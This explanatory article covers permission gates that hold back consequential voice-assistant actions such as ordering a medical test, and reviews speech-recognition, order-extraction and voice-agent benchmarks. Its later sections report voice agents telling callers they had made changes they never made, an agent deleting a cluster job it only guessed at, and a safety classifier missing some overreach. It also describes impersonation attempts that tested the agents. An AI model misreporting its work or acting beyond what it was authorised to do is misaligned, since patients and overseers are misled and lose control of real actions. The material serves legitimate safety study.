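# Permission gating for consequential actions in voice assistants, such as ordering a medical test by speech

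## How a voice assistant turns speech into action, and where approval fits

A voice assistant is software that carries out spoken requests made through a smart speaker, a phone or a clinic's telephone line. Most requests, such as for a song or a weather forecast, need no approval. Others are for consequential actions, which cost money, affect health, change a record, need legal authority or are hard to undo. Permission gating means adding a check, called a gate, that holds such an action back until somebody approves it or it meets some other stated condition.

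The standard example is a patient who asks for a COVID-19 test. The patient may have good health reasons for wanting the test but, for medical and liability reasons, may lack the authority to order it alone. *The MIT Voice Name System* (Subirana and Levinson, 2022), a white paper mostly from MIT's Auto-ID Laboratory, describes this case in only a few lines of a passage on software design. Its main subject is a naming system that would route spoken requests to the right company's assistant, much as the internet's domain name system routes web addresses. Subirana and Levinson propose that programmers mark some operations as needing extra permission. When a conversation reaches one of these, the assistant prints or speaks a notice that the request needs further approval. They would build this with a decorator, a design pattern in which one piece of software wraps another.

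Subirana and Levinson tried out parts of their system on a light switch, shopping lists and flash cards, but they report no test of the medical idea. They also don't specify who would approve a request, how it would reach that person, or what would happen to it in the meantime. Working out these details is probably harder than marking an operation as sensitive.

### From wake word to action

*Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2023) describes the usual path of a request through a home assistant. The device listens for a wake word, such as "Alexa", then records the speech that follows and sends it to a cloud service, which transcribes it. Other software parses the transcript to work out which feature (a "skill", in Amazon's vocabulary) the user wants, out of thousands made by Amazon and outside developers. The skill runs and returns text, which the service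 converts into speech.

Subirana and Levinson start the path one step earlier, with the speaker's thought. The thought becomes speech, the speech becomes text, the software matches the text to a command, and the command becomes an action. They concede that software cannot check the first step, because a tired person may think one thing and say another, and software cannot inspect the thought. They also note that some requests need confirmation, or approval from other people, before the action.

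A voice assistant should ask for approval after it interprets a request, when there is a definite action to approve, and before it executes that action, while the user can still prevent it rather than having to undo it. Subirana and Levinson plan to log every request so that users can reverse it, which works well enough for a shopping list but less well for a blood test once a nurse has drawn the sample.

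*Voice Agents*, a survey by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), calls this point in the path the commitment boundary. The software can revise its guess about the speaker's words or intention until that guess goes into a stored record, a plan or a request that is ready to run. The survey distinguishes this boundary from the moment when the speaker stops talking, because newer systems can begin preparing an action while the person is still speaking.

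Producing instructions while the user is still speaking reduces delay. Xu and colleagues cite DuplexSLA, a system that works this way. Across 900 test cases, it averaged 85.56% accuracy with a delay of 0.648 seconds, while a conventional chain of separate components averaged 91.33% but took 2.77 seconds. (The test compared each instruction with an expected answer and ran nothing on a real service.) For a medical order, waiting two more seconds seems acceptable. Suppose a patient says, "Order me a COVID test, no, wait, I had one yesterday." Software that acts after the first five words would place an order that the patient cancels in the same sentence.

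### From fixed commands to tool calls

Developers have changed how they build the interpretation step, which affects where a gate can go. In the older design, which Seymour and colleagues describe, a developer defines intents (things the user might want done), utterances (phrases that trigger an intent) and slots (details, such as the city in a weather question). The COVID-19 request might become an intent called "order test" with "COVID-19" in a slot for the type of test.

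Huey, the command language in the MIT paper, is stricter still, with a fixed grammar built around a verb phrase followed by a noun phrase. The software parses "Add bananas" into a verb and an item, then turns these into a three-line program that updates the list. Subirana and Levinson wanted this rigidity partly so that people could predict what a device would do and partly to limit how much personal conversation it collected. But somebody has to write a rule for every way of phrasing a request. With long spoken requests for an expense sheet, Subirana and Levinson call trying to cover every variant "a losing battle". *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (2026) similarly describes intents and slots in general as coping badly with unusual phrasing and needing constant maintenance by hand.

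Today's assistants mostly rely on a large language model that issues tool calls. A tool call is a structured instruction asking other software to do something, with named values filled in. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) breaks the process into four steps:

1. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of its inputs.
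2. If the request calls for a tool, the model outputs the tool's name and the input values in a fixed format.
3. The surrounding software, not the model, runs the corresponding function.
4. The model turns the result into a spoken or written reply, or issues another call.

For permission gating, the handover between the second and third steps matters most. The model outputs only text, such as order_test(patient = "J. Smith", test = "COVID-19"), and no test is ordered until other software acts on that text. A gate between these steps can work whether or not the model has correctly judged that the request needs approval.

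Commercial assistants have moved in this direction. Amazon says Alexa+, its assistant rebuilt around language models, works across tens of thousands of services and devices through "experts", which bundle systems, instructions and application programming interfaces (APIs, the connections through which one program uses another). According to All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), developers can now expose their business functions through APIs instead of mapping phrases to intents. Developers therefore no longer control an action by choosing the phrases that trigger it, so any restriction has to attach to the action itself.

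The newer design, tool calling, also seems to be more accurate. *Spoken Function Calling* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared tool calls with intents and slots, using the same requests and the same models. For "delete my doctor appointment reminder for tomorrow morning at 8 AM", the tool call captured both the appointment and the time, while the intent-and-slot version lost the time. Tool calls were 5 to 18 percentage points more accurate overall, and nearly all of the gain came from getting the details right rather than picking the right action. In one comparison on simple spoken requests, a model without extra training got everything right 64% of the time with tool calls and 54% with intents and slots.

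Some of that gap comes from labelling errors. In another example, about a dentist appointment, the intent-and-slot output had the correct time but was marked wrong because it used the label "start_time" instead of "time". The scoring isn't unfair, since a program looking for "time" would have missed it too. A language model wrote the requests and a speech synthesiser read them aloud. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that tool calls beat the older format, but weaker evidence of how either would handle real speech, such as a feverish patient on a bad phone line.

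### Four questions inside "permission"

The gate has to check authorisation as well as accuracy because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a tool call can be correct in every detail and still be unauthorised. In the COVID-19 case, "permission" combines four questions, with different answers from different people.

Only the speaker can really confirm that the assistant heard correctly and understood what they meant. "I should probably get a COVID test" could be a request to the assistant or a remark to somebody across the kitchen. Even a clear request may not specify whether the patient wants a laboratory test or a home kit.

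The speaker may be the patient, a teenage son or a visitor. Xu and colleagues observe that confusing two speakers may produce an irrelevant reply in a system that only answers questions, but a system that acts can carry out a request on behalf of the wrong person. If the request is for a medical test, the order and later the result could end up in the wrong patient's record.

Recognising a voice gives evidence about who spoke, but Xu and colleagues insist that this is not the same as authorisation. The software may identify the patient perfectly, but the patient may not be an authorised person, meaning someone the law allows to order that particular test. The notice that Subirana and Levinson propose deals with whether the speaker is allowed to order the test. Elsewhere in their paper, they sketch a login scheme for establishing who is speaking, with extra proof of identity for sensitive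 commands.

A doctor with the legal authority to order a test can still order one that isn't clinically sensible. A patient who tested positive yesterday may gain little from another test today, and one who is struggling to breathe needs help before a swab result would be ready.

A good answer to one of these questions can't make up for a bad answer to another. *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) applies similar reasoning to whole systems, proposing "non-compensatory" safety gates so that strong average performance cannot offset a critical failure. In a hypothetical example, missing one warning sign could be enough to keep a Somali-language system for following up patients after surgery out of use. Hussein presents the framework as an untested proposal, and it concerns whether to deploy a system, not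 whether to place an order. Still, the same rule makes sense for a single request, because 99% confidence in the words doesn't establish who may order the test.

### Patients at home, callers and clinicians

How hard each question is depends a good deal on where the conversation takes place.

The COVID-19 example is easiest to picture at home, with a patient talking to a smart speaker or phone. This is the hardest setting because all four questions may be unanswered at once. The device may belong to someone else in the household, and there may be no clinician involved. Consumer assistants are nonetheless moving into healthcare. Pennic (2026), in *Zocdoc and Google Partner to Enable Agentic Booking Inside Gemini*, reports a partnership that lets patients book medical appointments in Google's Gemini app by typing or talking.

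A caller to a clinic's phone line is in a different position, since the clinic has records to check and staff who can take over. In *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine*, Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar (2025) contrast older chatbots, which followed a pre-coded series of questions, with new telephone agents, which compose their replies during the conversation. With the new agents, a call about an appointment can easily turn into a call about chest pain. Adams and colleagues class scheduling and billing as low-risk tasks, and medical advice and triage as high-risk.

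In November 2026 Amazon Web Services expanded Amazon Connect Health, whose agents now handle incoming patient calls on their own. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) quotes the company's director of healthcare AI, who told a conference that health systems describe up to 60% of patient calls as routine, including those about bookings, refills and opening hours. *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access* (Pennic, 2026) adds password resets for patient portals. Clinics get these calls all day, but even a routine request can have consequences for the patient. A prescription refill affects health, and a password reset can open a medical record to whoever is on the line.

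Patients already accept medical tests by phone, too. Adams and colleagues describe an AI agent that called people about colorectal cancer screening, and 18.2% of Spanish speakers and 7.1% of English speakers opted in to a stool test. This is nearly the reverse of the COVID-19 case, because the screening programme had chosen the test before the call and the patient only had to accept it.

The third setting is a clinician speaking orders into an electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a clinic keeps patient data and places orders. Vanderbilt Health describes work on "Hey Epic!", a voice assistant for Epic's EHR, with more than 150 other academic medical centres taking part in development and testing. The assistant is meant to let a physician say "order a cholesterol test" as if to a colleague. Yaa Kumah-Crystal, the physician leading the work at Vanderbilt, told the computer to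 order a nutrition referral without turning away from her patient. The speaker will often be both logged in and authorised, so the remaining questions are whether the assistant understood the order correctly and whether the order makes clinical sense. Kumah-Crystal worried that the assistant would misinterpret commands and frustrate doctors.

### What speech lacks compared with a screen

In all three settings, asking for approval by voice is harder than asking for it on a screen. A screen can show the patient's name, the test, the place and the price until somebody presses a button, while spoken details are gone once the assistant has read them out. Subirana and Levinson note that people may find it hard or impossible to remember the start of a long spoken list, and their example of a shop assistant offers four items at a time. Seymour and colleagues raise a similar problem with Alexa's spoken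 requests for permission to share personal data, which can carry only so much usable information and give the user eight seconds to respond.

Anyone within range can also answer a permission question. Subirana and Levinson write that smart speakers typically act on commands from anyone they pick up, and that once an owner has linked an Amazon account, anyone talking to the device can order common items. A phone app is at least protected by the phone's lock. Seymour and colleagues point out that listeners also can't distinguish Amazon's permission questions from speech written by an outside developer, because both come in the same voice.

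Seymour and colleagues reproduce a sample conversation from Amazon's developer documentation in which a user books a taxi. The user has to say "I approve" to share a name, location and phone number. The assistant then quotes a fare of fifteen dollars and asks whether to book the ride. This time it accepts a plain "yes", a less distinctive word that people say all day without much thought. If an assistant asked "Shall I order the COVID-19 test?" in the same way, a "yes" might show that somebody in the room wanted the test, but it wouldn't show that this person was the patient, or that the patient could order it.

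## Errors between the spoken request and the order

A permission gate placed just before an action receives only the finished tool call, unless a developer also passes it the conversation. If the speech recogniser gets the test's name wrong, or the language model adds a detail that nobody gave, the call looks just like a correct one, and a clinician who approves it authorises the wrong test. An assistant can also tell a patient that it has ordered a test without issuing any call, and that error never reaches the gate.

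The best evidence on misheard names comes from medical speech, but the best evidence on wrong actions and false reports of success comes from simulated billing and customer-service calls, so it applies only roughly to medicine.

### Misheard names

Voice assistants used to be poor at medical vocabulary. Palanica, Thommandram and colleagues (2019), in *Do you understand the words that are comin outta my mouth?*, recorded 46 people saying the brand and generic names of the 50 most dispensed drugs in the United States, then played the recordings to three assistants. Google Assistant recognised 84.3% of the generic names, Siri 51.2% and Alexa 45.5%. Alexa tended to split a name wherever the speaker paused, so "atorvastatin" became "a tour of staten". It recognised 53.0% of all names from speakers with Canadian accents and 41.7% from those with foreign accents. This gap was smaller for Siri and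 not significant for Google Assistant.

Some of the errors came from mispronunciation. Speakers pronounced only 55.6% of generic names fully correctly, and Google Assistant recognized 95.5% of those correctly. Alexa gave no response to 19.1% of generic names, which at least lets the user know that something went wrong. Siri and Google Assistant always responded, so all their errors were wrong names.

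Speech recognition has improved a lot since then. Researchers usually measure it by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, puts professional human transcribers at around 6%. On German medical interviews, *Benchmarking von ASR-Modellen im deutschen medizinischen Kontext* (2026) reports 3.0% for the best commercial system and 12.6% for Whisper Large-v3, a widely used open model from OpenAI. Results on medical dictation vary much more. *MedASR* (2026), which introduces a small model trained for this purpose, compares three models on five test sets. On the hardest set, Whisper Large-v3 had an error rate of 44.5%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.3% and MedASR 9.9%.

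An average error rate over all words isn't very informative for an order, since one wrong word can change what is ordered. Behling (2026), in *MedWER*, points out that a transcript can be 95% correct and still name the wrong drug. In PriMock57, a set of 57 mock primary-care consultations, medical terms make up only 2.7% of the words. Behling therefore scored medical terms separately and counted each multi-word name as a single unit, so "insulin lispro" in place of "insulin glargine" counts as entirely wrong. On accented English with real drug names, a small version of Whisper had an error rate of 23.0% on all words and 30.8% on medical terms. MedASR's rates were nearly equal, at 17.9% and 18.6%.

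The models were small and ran with basic settings, so commercial products probably do better. The gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone. Behling's list of medical terms leaves out laboratory vocabulary because no suitable open source for it existed, so the figures cover drugs and diagnoses but not the names of tests.

*Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) treats dose errors as the most consequential transcription errors, because a recording doesn't show the packaging or the quantity. It warns that clinicians short of time can easily miss these errors, which weakens the assumption that a person approving an order will notice a misheard number.

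Speech recognisers also make errors on very short words, which is a problem for any gate that waits for a spoken "yes". *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review, describes evaluations in which Google and Amazon systems got "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong over 90% of the time, usually by dropping or distorting them. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a paper about a clinical phone assistant, notes that the Spanish "sí" can be transcribed as "C" or "sea", which can lead to an incorrect clinical confirmation. It also reports that general Arabic recognisers often have error rates above 30% on medication names.

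Speech recognition accuracy still depends heavily on the speaker. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) found average error rates as low as 12–18% for Kenyan and Ugandan English, but above 25% for many systems on West and North African accents. In a home-care study summarised in *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, Amazon's general transcription service had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients.

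A clinic that upgrades its speech recogniser may not reduce errors for all of its patients. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of English accents. For some minority accents, the error rate rose from one generation of a system to the next, by as much as 65 percentage points.

### Missing and wrong details

Even if a recogniser transcribes "I'd like some blood tests" perfectly, the software can't place an order until somebody says which tests, and usually why and when. The closest measurements come from doctors' speech. *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes a research competition in which six teams used language models to extract medical orders from transcripts of consultations.

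The competition drew on a dataset called SIMORD, which Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models*, built from PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, another collection of simulated consultations. Medically trained annotators read each conversation and wrote down the orders as a doctor would enter them in the EHR afterwards. Their agreement with one another was 0.768. Each order has four fields:

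- a description, such as the drug and dose or the name of the test
- a type, which is medication, laboratory test, imaging or follow-up
- a reason, if the doctor gave one
- the lines of the conversation that the order came from, called its provenance

In one example, a doctor puts a patient on 40 milligrams of Lasix a day, asks for a hemoglobin A1c test in about a month, and tells the patient to continue taking omeprazole. The reference answer includes the Lasix and the test but not the omeprazole, because the doctor mentioned an existing prescription without renewing it. A system therefore has to distinguish orders from other talk about treatment. Even the reference answer's description of the test omits the timing.

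The organisers first paired each system's orders with the correct ones by the words their descriptions shared. The match score is an F1 score, which balances the share of the system's orders that are real against the share of real orders that it found, so it falls when the system invents orders or leaves them out. If a doctor gives ten orders and a system lists ten, eight of them real, it scores 80%. The other scores measure how well the system filled in each field. The test set had 100 conversations with 255 orders. The table gives percentages for the two best teams and for the organisers' baseline, a simple prompt.

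| Score | WangLab (GPT-4) | silver_shaw (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Baseline (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 81.8 | 76.4 | 63.6 |
| Type | 81.5 | 74.7 | 59.3 |
| Description | 66.8 | 64.1 | 39.5 |
| Provenance | 63.0 | 60.4 | 1.0 |
| Reason | 29.5 | 41.3 | 20.4 |
| Average of the four fields | 60.2 | 60.1 | 30.1 |

Once the models had found an order, they rarely confused a laboratory test with a drug. They did worst at identifying the reason for the order, which doctors often spread over several parts of a conversation and annotators recorded less often. A clinician asked to approve a test without seeing the reason has less information to judge whether the test makes sense.

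The description score is harder to interpret because it counts shared words. If the correct description is "lasix 40 milligrams a day" and a system writes "lasix 400 milligrams a day", four of the five words match and the description scores 80%. A tenfold overdose can therefore score higher than a harmless paraphrase, so the 66.8% score does not measure the proportion of orders that would be safe to place.

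Other errors change the number of orders. In their SIMORD experiments, Corbeil and colleagues noticed that models occasionally merged several laboratory tests into one order when a doctor listed them together. A permission gate would then present one order for approval, although the doctor had wanted several tests.

In *EXL Health AI Lab at MEDIQA-OE 2025*, Balachandran, Durgapraveen and colleagues (2025) found that a plain prompt containing one worked example did better than a prompt that made the same model reason in repeated steps. The plain prompt averaged 54.9% and the stepwise one 37.0%, partly because the extra reasoning introduced relationships that weren't in the conversation. Balachandran and colleagues caution that the competition used clean, manually prepared transcripts, and that stepwise reasoning might do better on the noisy output of a speech recogniser. They also found the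 annotations inconsistent about what counts as an order.

### Asking one clarifying question

An assistant that lacks a detail can ask for it. Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*. Their system drafts a list of orders from a transcript, asks the clinician a question of at most 20 words, and updates the list using the clinician's answer of at most five words. To imitate real gaps, they altered a fifth of each MEDIQA-OE conversation. One alteration replaced medical terms with everyday language, so "order a lipid panel" became "run some bloodwork".

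With the everyday wording, the match score was 52.9% before any question, 60.9% after one question and 65.2% with up to five. One question also raised the score from 51.7% to 59.8% when parts of the conversation were missing, and from 54.9% to 60.7% when vague references such as "same as last time" replaced details. On intact transcripts, the score fell from 70.5% to 69.5% after one question.

Questions hardly helped with misheard words either (67.4% to 68.0%), though these had lowered the score by only about three points. Cohen and colleagues' examples of mishearing include "Lorazepam" for "Losartan". Both are real drugs, so the transcript may contain nothing to prompt a question, and probably only reading the order back to the speaker would expose the mistake.

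The gains from asking questions are a best case, because a language model played the clinician and could see both the original transcript and the correct list of orders. Real clinicians may be busy or mistaken, and a patient who asks for "some blood tests" may not know which ones. When Cohen and colleagues applied the same method to clinical notes and billing codes, about 9% of questions made the result worse. Often the system had asked about something already settled, then rewrote its draft even though the answer added nothing new.

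Their results also help interpret the competition scores. Even when they gave the system the correct orders, it scored only 76.4% on the original conversations, so a good part of the shortfall from 100% comes from the model's rewording and from the scoring. Their newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 70.1% with a standard prompt, well below the 81.8% that WangLab got with GPT-4 and detailed instructions. For this task, careful instructions seem to matter at least as much as a newer model.

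Some missing details were never spoken. Cohen and colleagues used a language model to classify the facts missing from draft notes of 3,000 real primary-care visits. It attributed 32.9% to information found only in the patient's record, 2.6% to everyday phrasing and 0.8% to garbled speech. The study examined notes rather than orders, and nobody checked the labels individually, but an assistant may be able to fill many gaps by checking the record before asking anyone.

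### Speech from someone else in the room

A recogniser can also get every word right but attribute the words to the wrong person. The most detailed evidence comes from *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), which describes VAmoS Energy, a benchmark built around a utility company's billing line. An AI system plays the caller and makes two to four requests, such as paying part of a bill and then switching to paperless billing. The voice agent that answers has 16 tools connected to working billing and loan software. Like an agent that orders medical tests, it has to turn speech into a change in somebody's record.

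Meyer and colleagues ran 100 tasks three times on each of 14 voice systems. They excluded 402 of the 4,200 calls because of faults in the benchmark, such as a simulated caller that departed from its script. A call counted as completed only if the system followed the rules on account access, made exactly the right changes, and met the remaining requirements, such as stating the correct amount.

With no background sound, agents completed 38.7% of calls. Street noise made no obvious difference (41.4%), but café chatter lowered the figure to 27.4%. With a television on, agents completed 8.6%, and nine of the 14 systems completed fewer than 5%. Meyer and colleagues had adjusted the recordings to the same average level, so intelligible speech seems to disrupt calls more than noise alone. Agents mistook the broadcast for the caller's voice, answered it, or broke off their replies. Better settings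 might help, since the researchers had left noise reduction off in at least two of the systems.

Voice agents can also respond to sounds that aren't meant for them. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated callers who coughed, murmured "mm-hmm" while the agent spoke, or said "hold on" to somebody else. OpenAI's voice agent correctly ignored such sounds only 6% of the time, compared with 54% for Google's and 57% for xAI's. But Google's agent also failed to respond to nearly a third of what callers said to it. When a patient is ordering a test, the first kind of error may lead the agent to act on a relative's remark, and the second may cause it to miss the patient saying "no, stop".

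### The wrong action

Background speech explains only part of the failures, since agents failed most VAmoS Energy calls even in clean audio. Over all conditions, completion ranged from 17.3% for a system built with the Pipecat framework and GPT-4.1 mini to 44.7% for xAI's Grok Voice. Meyer and colleagues deliberately chose difficult tasks, so a typical customer would presumably fare better. Six systems that all used GPT-4.1 mini ranged from 17.3% to 36.4%, so the language model wasn't the only factor.

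Agents respected the account access rules on 99.0% of calls but made the required account changes correctly on only 54.8%. On 44.4% of calls, they respected the access rules but got the account changes wrong. The 99.0% is partly due to gating, because the agent cannot open an account until the caller gives a matching account number, full name and one further detail, such as a postal code. But a call also counts as respecting the rules if the caller never gets through verification, provided the agent reveals nothing and doesn't use the account tools, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents identified people correctly.

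Agents completed 56.3% of calls with two requests, 34.9% with three and 23.8% with four. They sometimes omitted a confirmed action because the caller had moved on to the next request. The calls with more requests involved different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding a request. Still, a patient who asks for a test, a refill and an appointment in one call makes the call harder for the software to handle.

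The first version of *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 3,300 simulated calls to a bank's credit-card line, and completion rates ranged from 43.0% to 71.0%. One rule required agents to offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it. When callers demanded a replacement without the freeze, agents handled only 1 of 33 calls correctly. This kind of error matters for medical orders, which may also require an earlier step, such as asking about symptoms.

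The bank's agents also had to follow written instructions to keep account details private, because no software withheld those details from them. They resisted all 33 attempts by a caller posing as a branch manager. But when callers tried to find out which of their verification answers had been wrong, agents handled only 13 of 33 calls correctly. In VAmoS Energy, the agent can't leak this information because the verification tool never provides it. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but this is a reasonable argument for enforcing an access rule in code.

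τ-Voice separates the difficulty of speech from the difficulty of the task. Ray and colleagues gave the same 278 customer-service tasks to text and voice systems. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85%, while the voice agents completed 31–51% in clean audio and 26–38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions. On the retail tasks, accents alone cost xAI's agent 18 percentage points and Google's only one. The accents came from a speech synthesiser, so these differences are only indicative.

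| Benchmark | Type of call | Voice systems | Calls completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Voice | Retail, airline and telecom service | 3 | 31–51% in clean audio, 26–38% in realistic audio |
| VAmoS Bench | Credit-card support | 11 | 43.0–71.0% |
| VAmoS Energy | Utility billing, two to four requests per call | 14 | 17.3–44.7% |

VAmoS Energy includes newer voice models than τ-Voice, such as Gemini 3.8 Live and GPT-Live 1, and they still failed most of its calls. Its lower scores don't mean that voice agents got worse during 2026, because the tasks and the systems both changed.

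Ray and colleagues examined 91 failed calls on tasks that text models, or voice agents in clean audio, could usually manage. They blamed the agent for 77 of the failures, including 29 errors of reasoning, 26 errors of transcription, and 12 fabrications. Agents most often got stuck on identifying the caller, because they misheard names and email addresses even when the caller spelled them out. Better speech recognition would therefore fix many failures but leave at least as many caused by errors of reasoning.

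### Actions reported but never taken

In one of the fabrications in τ-Voice, an agent told a caller, "I've updated your shipping address," without making any tool call. In the first VAmoS benchmark, Meyer and colleagues conservatively counted at least 27 clear mismatches between what agents said and what they did, across 10 of the 11 agents. In 14 of these, no recorded tool call supported the agent's claim. One agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending card replacement and ordered a new one, when it had only placed the new order.

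Callers can't easily detect false reports from the agent. In VAmoS Energy, the simulated caller considered its goal met on 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of those (54.2%) failed the check. Not all of these were false reports, because a call could also fail if the agent left out a required figure or skipped a confirmation. But the caller heard only the agent's assurances and couldn't see the account. A patient on the phone is in a similar position, and a satisfaction survey after the call would not reveal the problem.

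A language model did the checking, so some verdicts are wrong. In a trial run, it agreed with a conventional program on 99.1% of 744 checks. Meyer and colleagues re-examined 116 suspicious verdicts and found that 43 calls had been wrongly failed and one wrongly passed. They removed the errors they confirmed, but similar ones may remain among the calls they didn't review, so the true failure rate could be somewhat lower.

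Agents can also mislead users unintentionally by repeating an incomplete result. In three of the VAmoS Energy tasks, none of which any system solved, a customer had paid the current bill but missed an instalment on a payment plan. The main account tool showed zero arrears because it covered only bills, and agents repeated that figure without checking the payment-plan tool. An assistant that searches only one clinic's records could similarly report that a patient has had no earlier tests when another clinic had ordered some.

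Xu and colleagues separate three events that are easy to confuse: choosing a tool, running it, and confirming that the intended change took place. With a permission gate, the assistant may also have prepared the order correctly while someone still has to approve it. The assistant should then tell the patient that the test is awaiting approval. If it says "I've ordered your test" instead, the patient may wait at home for a test that no one has authorised, even though the gate worked as intended.

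## Deciding which requests need approval

A voice assistant that asked for approval of every request would be unusable, so its software has to identify the consequential ones. Developers can assign each operation a fixed label, write rules about the details of a request, or use a model to estimate the risk from the conversation. Working systems often combine these methods because each can miss risks that another catches.

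### Fixed labels

Subirana and Levinson proposed labeling some operations as needing extra permission. Google already uses such labels for smart homes. Under its *Secondary User Verification* rules, developers must have Google's assistant ask for a PIN before it unlocks a door, opens a garage, disarms an alarm, switches a camera on or off, or reboots a router. Locking a door doesn't require a PIN.

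OpenAI has a similar label for GPT Actions, which let a customised ChatGPT call outside software. According to OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions*, a developer can mark an operation, such as booking and paying for a hotel room, as "consequential". ChatGPT then asks the user for approval every time and hides the "always allow" button. Microsoft uses the same label in Copilot and advises developers to apply it to any action with side effects in another system.

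If a developer doesn't label an operation, ChatGPT goes by the type of web request and treats the operation as consequential unless it only fetches data. A developer forum thread, *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT*, quotes this default, and one participant happily reports that marking an operation as not consequential works. Developers also have to answer for a product that annoys users, which gives them a reason to mark too few operations as consequential.

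The default is easy to apply and mostly errs towards asking for approval, but fetching data can be harmful. An assistant that reads out an HIV result in a shared kitchen may do serious damage even though it changes no record. A single label is also too coarse for medical orders, because the operation order_test gets the same label whether the test is a COVID-19 swab or a genetic test with implications for the patient's relatives.

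### Rules about the details

Rules can depend on which test the patient wants, for whom, at what cost and how often. An older Chinese-language version of the Google page, *次要使用者驗證*, describes how a developer can have the assistant challenge a request to open the door only when the owner's electronic key fob isn't nearby.

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *AGENTAO*, set out a general form for such decisions. Agentao is software that sits between a language model and its tools, and it maps every proposed tool call to one of three outcomes:

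D(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, ask or deny

The tool is the operation the model requests, and the arguments are the values it fills in. The state is the situation at the time, such as whether the session permits changes. The policy is the set of rules in force. Each rule has one condition each on the tool's name, the arguments, and the state, and an outcome that applies if all three hold.

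Jin and colleagues designed Agentao for agents that edit files and run commands on a computer, but the form carries over easily. A clinic's phone line might have rules like these invented ones:

| Tool | Arguments | State | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| get_opening_hours | Any | Any | Allow |
| order_test | COVID-19, for the caller | Caller verified, no such test this week | Ask |
| order_test | Any test, for somebody else | No permission on file to act for that patient | Deny |

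Agentao checks a call in a fixed order:

1. It denies anything on a list of actions that are always unsafe.
2. It denies any change if the session is read-only.
3. It denies calls that break a restriction set for the current task.
4. It applies the first matching rule from the user or the host application.
5. It applies the first matching rule for the session's mode, such as "plan", which allows the agent to look at things but not to alter them.
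6. If nothing has matched, it asks when the tool's own label requires confirmation, and otherwise allows the call.

Because the fourth step stops at the first match, if a clinic lists "allow COVID-19 tests" above "ask if the patient had one this week", the second rule will never apply. The last step is more worrying because, although Jin and colleagues block malformed calls and unknown tools, they allow a known tool that no rule covers and nobody has labelled. For medical orders, it would be safer to end with "ask" or "deny".

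Rules also depend on the software's data. A limit of one test a week fails if the records are incomplete, and rules about price or frequency cannot detect that the caller was joking. Jin and colleagues claim no formal guarantee of safety, but they insist on enforcing permissions in the surrounding software instead of relying on instructions to the model.

### Irreversible actions and verified skills

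Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, bases the decision mainly on whether the software can undo an action. An action is reversible if the software can restore the previous state without anybody else's cooperation. By this definition, a draft order in the clinic's own record is reversible, but an order sent to an outside laboratory isn't, even if the laboratory would probably agree to cancel it.

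Metere uses "skill" differently from Amazon, to mean a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to do a particular job. A malicious or carelessly written skill can cause the agent to make harmful tool calls, and a digital signature proves only who endorsed the skill, not how it behaves. Every irreversible call therefore goes to a human for approval until the skill is verified.

Verifying a skill reduces the number of approval requests. At the level called "declared", a trusted reviewer vouches that the skill does only what its manifest lists, and the listed irreversible calls no longer need human approval. Irreversible calls outside the list still do, although in another passage of the paper the software refuses unlisted calls outright. "Tested" skills have also passed trials with agents prompted to be destructive. "Formal" would require a machine-checked proof, which Metere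 calls aspirational. The operator sets the level before a session starts, and the agent can't raise it. Metere prefers four fixed levels to a continuous trust score because an agent might raise the score through argument.

The trials compare the log of approved actions with what actually changed. Across 27,000 simulated runs, this comparison raised no false alarms and caught every planted fault, including unapproved actions and approved actions that hit the wrong target. But it doesn't check content, so if the software approves a write to a file and the agent writes something false there, the comparison misses it. A skill verified for sending orders to a laboratory could therefore send the right laboratory an order for the wrong test without anyone being asked to approve it, so the clinic would still need rules about the order itself.

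### Judging risk from context

A model can account for factors that no rule covers. The best-documented example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which can run commands on a user's computer. Its "auto" mode, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), combines all three methods. A fixed list allows tools that can't change anything, and rules allow edits inside the project folder, which are easy to reverse. Every other action goes to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block it.

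The classifier receives the user's messages and the tool calls but not the assistant's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. In one incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier should block that deletion because the user never identified that job. A voice assistant that hears "my usual blood test" and picks the nearest name in a catalogue is making the same kind of guess.

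The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, but the sample is small and the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a loosely related remark as consent. This weakness is worrying for voice assistants, because a remark such as "I really ought to get that checked" could be mistaken for permission.

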